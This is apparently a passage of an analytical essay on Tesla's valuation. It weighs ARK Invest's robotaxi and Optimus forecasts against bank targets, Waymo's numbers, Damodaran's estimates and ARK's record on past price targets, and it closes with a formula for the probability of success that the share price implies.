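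The most likely explanation is that ARK assumes Tesla will rent the robots out. 金融界 describes the Optimus business as "robot-as-a-service" and refers to a million robots deployed, not sold. The report's wording is weak evidence because it credits an AI news service for its information, but the arithmetic is consistent with renting. A robot rented out for every hour of the year at about $24 an hour would bring in $212,000, and that rate is in the range of what an American employer might pay a person. Renting would make the forecast coherent, but it would still be hard to meet, because the robots would have to work almost without a break at close to a human wage, and most of them would have to be in place by the start of the year.

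### How much depends on robotaxis

In 2024 ARK's target for 2029 was $2,600 per share. Keeney and colleagues wrote that the target would be about $350 without any possibility of a robotaxi network. Fortune (2024) calculated that Tesla's stock would gain 1,350% over five years if it reached $2,600 and 95% if it reached $350. The $350 scenario played no real part in ARK's bear case, because ARK saw a negligible chance that Tesla would fail to launch a robotaxi service within five years.

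ARK correctly predicted that Tesla would launch a robotaxi service. Its median date was late 2025, and ARK Invest's *Tesla Discloses Robotaxi Roadmap For 2026, & More* (2026) counts the service as running from June 2025. But the first cars had a human supervisor on board, and a service that still pays someone to sit in each car earns far less than the profits in ARK's model.

An investor in 2024 who gave robotaxis an even chance of working would have valued Tesla at $1,475 a share, halfway between $2,600 if they worked and $350 if they didn't. That was still about eight times the share price at the time. A sceptic of the high valuation therefore has to dispute how much money robotaxis would make, as well as whether they will work.

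Tesla could build a large robotaxi business and still leave shareholders with little gain, because the value of that business is the product of the size of the fleet, the revenue per car, the profit margin and the valuation multiple. If the first three turned out to be half of what ARK expects, its $13.3 trillion figure would shrink to an eighth, or about $1.7 trillion. That is roughly what the whole of Tesla is worth now, so after five years a shareholder would have gained little from robotaxis. Even then, Tesla would have four million driverless cars, a major achievement for a company that had about 500 giving rides in January 2026.

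A Monte Carlo model should in principle capture combinations of setbacks, but it can understate their likelihood if it draws each input separately. A bad draw for one input is then usually offset by a good draw for another, and the results bunch around the middle. In reality, a serious accident could slow approvals, keep passengers away and lower the valuation multiple all at once. ARK's range of $3,300 to $5,000 is narrow for a business this young, which suggests that its model gives little weight to several things going wrong together.

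ARK names a slower rollout as the main risk. Before the new model came out, Wood told Switzer, an Australian investment site, that users who found the rollout too aggressive could "dial it down" and see the result. This is the model's most useful feature, because even someone who thinks $4,400 is absurd can see what they would have to assume to justify the current price.

### What the banks do

Banks usually set targets for the next year or so, which exaggerates the gap between their figures and ARK's. A share price of $4,400 at the end of 2031 is worth about $2,100 today to an investor who wants a return of 15% a year. That is still more than five times the average Wall Street target of $397.83 that Ehsan reported in October. Of the 44 analysts' ratings he counted, 19 were some form of "buy", 21 were "hold" and four were some form of "sell".

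The banks are cautious about Tesla's total value, but many of them agree with ARK that cars are a small part of it. William Blair, an American investment bank, valued the car business at only $30 to $40 of a $475 share, or 6% to 8%. By that estimate, at least $435 of the share price was for energy, software, robotaxis and robots. Morgan Stanley's scenarios have ranged from $145 to $860 a share. The top of that range is about six times the bottom, whereas the top of ARK's is only one and a half times the bottom. Morgan Stanley's range is a more believable reflection of the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to buy.

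Some analysts start from the size of the market. According to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, the analyst Tom Narayan estimates a robotaxi market of $4.2 trillion, of which Tesla would need only a small share to support its valuation. Axios reported in 2025 that ARK had projected a market of $10 trillion. ARK's $753 billion of net ride revenue would be under 8% of its own market estimate but 18% of Narayan's. Assuming a small share is no safer than assuming a large one, because the market doesn't exist yet and its size is the least certain number in the calculation.

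FSD subscriptions, the AI product that people already pay for, can add little to either the banks' or ARK's valuations. ARK leaves them out of its public model because it expects robotaxis to dwarf them, according to Asianet Newsable. This is consistent with its forecast, but it means that the number of subscribers, the best evidence so far of demand for Tesla's AI, has no direct effect on ARK's price target.

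### Robotaxis or robots?

The optimists disagree about what would make Tesla so valuable. In September 2025 Musk said that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus. Axios noted that ARK had said days earlier that robotaxis could make up 90% of enterprise value by 2029. ARK's Cathie Wood told Morningstar that the firm's $2,600 share price forecast for 2029 had "nothing for Optimus". Yet Musk had called the analysis behind that forecast the "most accurate", Fortune (2024) reported.

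In its 2022 model, ARK Invest attributed 60% of Tesla's expected value to robotaxis. That share rose to nearly 90% in 2024 and is about 80% now that Optimus accounts for about 15% of revenue in the model.

Different time horizons explain some of the disagreement. ARK's forecast stops in 2031, while Musk's similar figure for revenue was for the long run. But the two claims cannot both be true in the same year at a price close to the one ARK forecasts. If robotaxis were worth $13.3 trillion and made up only a fifth of Tesla's value, the whole company would be worth over $66 trillion.

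The disagreement matters because evidence about one product is of little use in judging the other. ARK Invest (2026) does try to connect them, estimating that a humanoid robot's work is about 200,000 times as complex as a robotaxi's. It then extrapolates from the relationship between computing power and FSD's performance to conclude that Optimus could perform tasks at a human level by the end of the decade. According to 金融界, this would take about 4 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly 18 times what Tesla's two main clusters had in October. ARK projects that Tesla's total spending on AI infrastructure will rise from about $7 billion at the end of 2025 to $225 billion at the end of 2031.

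Extending a curve that far is risky even for driving, and ARK applies it to a different and much harder task. ARK also points out that a robot has to work reliably before anyone can put it where it would collect useful data, a problem that computing power alone won't solve. The case for robotaxis is therefore better supported than the case for robots, and Musk's 80% is more of an ambition than an estimate.

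### The case for valuing Tesla this way

An investor doesn't have to believe ARK's forecast of $4,400 a share in 2031 to buy Tesla. Discounted at 15% a year, $4,400 in 2031 is worth $2,100 today. If the shares would be worthless should the forecast fail, a chance of about one in six that it comes true would make them a fair bet at October's price. Valuing Tesla only on its present profits would amount to putting that chance at zero, which is hard to defend now that its cars are carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The calculation still depends on the $4,400 forecast, and the case for that forecast rests on Tesla's data, factories and costs.

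Tesla's customers had driven more than 15 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by October 2026, 金融界 reports. No company could collect that many miles with a test fleet, and self-driving software needs them to learn from rare situations. In 2024 ARK estimated that Tesla was gathering data about 110 times as fast as Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Supervised miles can train the software, but they don't prove that it is safe without supervision. Ehsan reports that Musk said that ideally "you want 99.999999% reliable". If that means per mile, it allows one failure in 100 million miles, ten times the distance that Tesla's robotaxis had covered without a human driver by December.

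Manufacturing is a stronger part of the case. Deploying 8.1 million robotaxis by the end of 2031 means adding about 1.6 million a year on average, fewer than the number of cars Tesla already makes each year. Tesla's present Cybercab capacity is only about a twelfth of the required rate, but it has built large car factories before. Gaining regulatory approval and passengers at that scale is harder. Tesla needs approval state by state in the US, and Ehsan notes that Tesla's management found New Jersey's rules "a little bit disheartening".

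At the Cybercab's current price, 8.1 million of them would cost about $243 billion. In the 2024 model, other companies bought most of the fleet, but Tesla now plans to keep most of its Cybercabs. In ARK's forecast, this expense would hardly be a problem, because a car that brings in $93,000 a year covers its purchase price in about four months. But few businesses stay that profitable for long, because high profits attract competitors.

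Costs are therefore the most important part of the argument. ARK estimates that by 2031 a Cybercab could cost 40% less per mile to run than Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5, if both are equally busy, because Tesla makes its own cars and software and uses cameras instead of more expensive sensors. That lead would be valuable if cameras alone prove safe enough, but it would not by itself produce the profits ARK expects. If, using the 2024 figures, a Tesla costs $0.20 a mile to run and the fare is $1, Tesla keeps $0.80. A rival with ARK's estimated cost disadvantage would spend about $0.33 a mile. If competition pushed fares down to that level, Tesla would still have the lowest costs, but it would keep only $0.13 a mile, a sixth as much. Lower fares would attract more passengers, but Tesla would need six times as many miles to make up the difference.

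## Checks on the forecasts: rival companies, past targets and the share price

Investors can't test ARK's forecast for 2031 directly yet, but they can compare Tesla with other companies and look at how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Tesla and the carmakers

A forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. Ehsan reports that in October 2026 the ratio was 159 for Tesla and 6 for General Motors. If Tesla's share price stayed the same, its profit per share would have to grow about 26-fold to bring its ratio down to GM's. Reaching that level in ten years would require growth of 39% a year, and shareholders would gain nothing. For the shares to return 10% a year as well, profit per share would have to grow about 53% a year.

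GM's ratio is a harsh standard. Fortune (2025) instead used 30, the average for the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Tesla could reach 30 in ten years, while returning 10% a year, if its profit per share grew by 30% a year. Few companies of its size have managed that, but matching GM's ratio would require much faster growth. However, the ratio of 159 is already based on a recovery in profit, since it implies about $2.31 a share and Tesla earned only $0.33 a share in the second quarter of 2026. If Tesla earned that much every quarter, the ratio would be nearly 280.

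Fortune also estimated Tesla's value from its existing profits alone. Excluding items outside its main business, Tesla earned $3.6 billion in the year to September 2025, about half as much as GM. At thirty times those earnings, Tesla would be worth $108 billion, but its market value was then $1.46 trillion. About 93% of that value therefore depended on profits Tesla had yet to earn. William Blair found a similar share by valuing the car business separately.

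Optimists reasonably argue that carmakers are the wrong comparison, because carmaking is a slow-growing business with thin margins. In 2019, Volkswagen's profit was 6% of its sales and Toyota's was 7%, according to *TSLA at $3,000?* (Tully, 2021). A company that sold rides could earn money from the same car for years, and investors would reasonably pay more for each dollar of its current profit. Gary Black of Future Fund accepts this kind of reasoning and held Amazon's shares before Amazon made a profit, but he sold his Tesla shares because of their valuation, according to *Gary Black Likes Elon Musk's Tesla But Not TSLA* (Shaikh, 2026). A high ratio of price to profit reflects how much growth investors expect, and comparing Tesla with carmakers doesn't help much in judging whether a robotaxi business will deliver that growth.

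### Tesla and Waymo

Waymo is a closer match for the business that ARK expects Tesla to build. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. In early November 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the research firm Sacra. It aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Eastmoney's *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来五倍* (2026).

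Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February. It is now discussing a sale of employees' shares that could value it at $140 billion, as Fóri (2026) reports in *Alphabet*. The talks are at an early stage and concern only about $500 million of shares, according to Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026), so the new valuation would be based on what a few buyers pay for well under 1% of the company.

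Waymo's $140 billion valuation is only about a twelfth of Tesla's market capitalisation. Waymo operates in 15 American cities and Tesla's service in eight, but even if Tesla's robotaxi business were already worth as much as Waymo, the rest of Tesla would have to be worth about $1.5 trillion to justify the share price. Optimists expect Tesla's advantage in manufacturing to make up the difference, but ARK's forecast of 8.1 million robotaxis is about 400 times the fleet Waymo plans for the end of 2027.

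Waymo's valuation also gives the optimists some support, because it shows that Musk's admirers are not the only investors willing to pay a high price for driverless cars. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February, so its investors paid about 355 times revenue, compared with about 15 times for Tesla.

Waymo's revenue per car is also encouraging. Sacra's estimate works out at about $17 a ride. At that fare, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $444 million a year, or $111,000 for each of Waymo's 4,000 cars, more than the roughly $93,000 ARK expects Tesla to earn per robotaxi. But Waymo can choose cities and districts where demand is strong, while a fleet 2,000 times as large would have to operate in many places where people travel less or can't pay as much.

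Waymo, the leading American robotaxi service, has not yet given investors any evidence for a profit margin like the 62% in ARK's model. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The loss was $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the loss is Waymo's, and a company that is entering new cities will spend heavily before it collects fares there.

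### Damodaran's valuation

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, has been valuing Tesla for more than a decade. He starts with a story about what the business will become, asks whether it is possible, plausible and probable, and then turns it into numbers for growth, profit margins, investment and risk, as Damodaran explains in *Globalization Backlash and Government Disruption!*

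Damodaran's story for Tesla has been ambitious. He writes in *Dissent and Debate* that in 2023 he assumed revenue would reach $412 billion in 2032 with an operating margin of 16%, which gives an operating profit of about $66 billion. He discounted future cash flows at 10.15% a year, falling to 9% as the company matured. This rate is the cost of capital, the return investors require for taking the risk. At 10.15%, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 38 cents today.

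According to O'Mahony (2025), in *Howard Lutnick is wrong about 'unbelievable', 'cheap' Tesla*, Damodaran valued the shares at $182 by January 2024 and bought some when the price fell to $170. In March 2025 he lowered his estimate to about $150, when the shares cost roughly $230. He gave three reasons for rethinking his view of Tesla. Hybrids had made a comeback, which weakened the belief that electric cars would inevitably take over. The Chinese carmaker BYD was beating Tesla in most of Asia and even in Europe. Musk's politics were also putting off buyers, while some shareholders who agreed with him worried that he was distracted.

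In *Investing Politics*, Damodaran (2025) also put the fair value of the S&P 500 about 12% below its level at the start of that year. His caution about the whole market can explain only part of his 35% gap for Tesla.

Damodaran has since sold Tesla shares. He told CNBC in 2025 that Tesla had become "a political stock" and that he was terrible at politics, according to Saleem (2025), in *Dean of Valuation Aswath Damodaran Tells Why He Sold Tesla (TSLA) Shares*. He did not give overvaluation as a reason, and he still liked the company. He said that if any chief executive could turn an electric car company into a robotics company, it was Musk.

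Damodaran's own record is mixed. In 2013 he projected that in a decade Tesla would have revenue of $65 billion and a margin of 12.5%. He reported that its revenue in the year to September 2023 was $95.9 billion, with a margin of 11.18%. Critics who say he underestimates Tesla can point to the revenue gap.

Since then he has erred in the other direction. Tesla's revenue was about $95 billion again in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 23% a year to reach $412 billion in 2032. Its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was under 3%, far below 16%. Yet the share price reached about $450 at the end of 2025, three times his March estimate. He was estimating what the shares were worth rather than predicting their price, but anyone who sold on the basis of his estimate missed a large gain.

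Damodaran's $150 valuation also predates Tesla's robotaxi service, so it is out of date. It is still useful for showing how much Tesla would have to achieve to justify a high share price. He assumed that Tesla would reach more than four times its present revenue and a higher margin than most carmakers earn, and still valued the shares at much less than their current price.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

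Some of ARK's price targets for Tesla have now reached their target dates. Tesla split each share into three in August 2022, so earlier targets must be divided by three to be comparable with current prices. Tully gives ARK's 2021 target as $3,000 for 2025, up from an earlier $1,400 for 2024. Keeney (2022), in *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2026*, raised the target to $4,600 for 2026. The table also includes Musk's April 2019 forecast that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

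| Forecaster and year | Forecast, adjusted for splits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; about 500 cars giving paid rides in January 2026 |
| ARK, 2020 | $467 a share in 2024 | Peak of $489 in December 2024; about $396 on 8 January 2025 |
| ARK, 2021 | $1,000 in 2025 (low case $500, high case $1,333) | About $450 at the end of 2025 |
| ARK, 2022 | $1,533 in 2026 (low case $967, high case $1,933) | About $400 in late November 2026 |

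Tesla traded at well under a fifth of ARK's 2024 target when ARK set it, and the shares briefly passed it on 18 December 2024, so the target was a good one by any ordinary standard. But the shares reached it in a year when Tesla had no robotaxis and, as The Logic (2025) points out, its annual vehicle sales fell for the first time since 2011. The result is therefore better evidence that ARK was right to be optimistic about the share price than that it understood the business.

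The next two targets were much too high. The price at the end of 2025 was less than half of ARK's expected value and a tenth below its low case. The price in November 2026 was about a quarter of the expected value and well under half of the low case. ARK gave each low case a one-in-four chance of proving too high, and the two forecasts covered mostly the same years, so two prices below the low case are not remarkable in themselves, but the size of the second miss is harder to excuse.

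ARK's forecasts for Tesla's business were less accurate than its forecasts for the shares, so judging ARK by the share price alone makes its model look better than it was. According to Tully, the 2021 model forecast 2025 revenue of $507 billion, against an actual figure of about $95 billion, and EBITDA of $176 billion, against about $15 billion. The share price still got 45% of the way to ARK's target because investors paid far more for each dollar of EBITDA than ARK had assumed.

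Supporters say that these forecasts were early rather than wrong. This is fairly convincing for robotaxis. In 2022, ARK assumed a launch between dates whose midpoint was 2024, and Tesla started its supervised service in June 2025. Keeney noted that Musk expected a launch in 2022, so ARK's date was much closer than his. Musk's million robotaxis were to be customers' cars that could drive themselves after a software update, and Tesla is still working towards that.

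Lateness doesn't explain the shortfall in car sales, however. In Keeney's example of a *bad* outcome, Tesla would sell 10 million cars in 2026. Barchart's *Michael Burry Says He Isn’t Shorting Tesla Stock* reports that Tesla sold 1.64 million in 2025, 9% fewer than the year before. It is on course for fewer than two million this year. Tully saw the problem in 2021. He calculated that Tesla would have to capture about 85% of the growth in world car sales by 2025, and the accounting expert Jack Ciesielski told him he didn't see "the competitive picture" in ARK's analysis.

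ARK's Keeney cited the commercial launches of two robotaxi companies, Waymo and GM's Cruise, as reasons for greater confidence in Tesla's robotaxis. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, which shows that a company can launch a robotaxi service and still not sustain it.

The other part of the defence is that shareholders still made money, though how much has depended heavily on when they bought. Tesla's shares cost about $233, adjusted for the split, just after ARK published its 2021 target. Anyone who bought then and held until the end of 2025 earned about 15% a year, a very good return even though the forecast failed. Those who bought at the price in Keeney's 2022 post, about $333, had earned only about 4% a year by late November 2026.

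### What the share price implies

A one-in-six chance of ARK's $4,400 makes October's price fair to an investor who wants 15% a year and expects worthless shares if the forecast fails. A general formula covers other assumptions. Suppose that a Tesla share will be worth H in 2031 if the company succeeds and L if it fails, and that p is the chance of success. The expected value in 2031 is then pH + (1 − p)L. An investor who pays P today and wants a return of r a year for n years needs that to equal P(1 + r)^n. Rearranging gives:

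p = (P(1 + r)^n − L) ÷ (H − L)

At October's price of $368, an investor who requires a return of 10% a year needs the shares to have an expected value of about $604 at the end of 2031, 5.2 years later. Suppose success means ARK's $4,400 and failure means $350, the figure ARK gave in 2024 for a Tesla with no prospect of robotaxis. The required probability of success is then (604 − 350) ÷ (4,400 − 350), or about 6%. If failure would leave the shares at only $100, it is about 12%.

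An optimist would consider these required chances low, but they depend on how much a share would be worth if Tesla succeeds. If success means $1,500 a share instead of $4,400, and failure still means $100, the required chance rises to 36%. An investor who gives $4,400 a 12% chance and another who gives $1,500 a 36% chance will both find $368 a fair price, although they imagine very different companies.

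Shares can be fairly priced and still be likely to lose money. If the chance of success is 12%, the shares end up at $100, a loss of 73%, in about seven cases out of eight. It can therefore be true both that Tesla will probably disappoint and that a few shares are worth holding.

The calculation considers only two outcomes, but Tesla could end up anywhere between them, and a middling result may be the most likely. ARK's $4,400 is an average that includes poor outcomes, so it is not strictly the value of success. The $350 was for 2029 rather than 2031. The required return of 10% may be too low for such a risky share, and using 15% instead would raise the two answers to about 10% and 15%. If Tesla merges with SpaceX, neither share value would apply.

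The share price also mostly reflects the opinions of people who think well of Tesla, rather than an average of everyone's. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, calls Tesla "ridiculously overvalued" but is not betting against it, according to Barchart. To bet against a stock by short selling, an investor borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later. If the price doubles in the meantime, the investor loses as much as the shares were sold for. Sceptics who stay away avoid that risk, but they have no shares to sell, so their opinion does little to lower the price.
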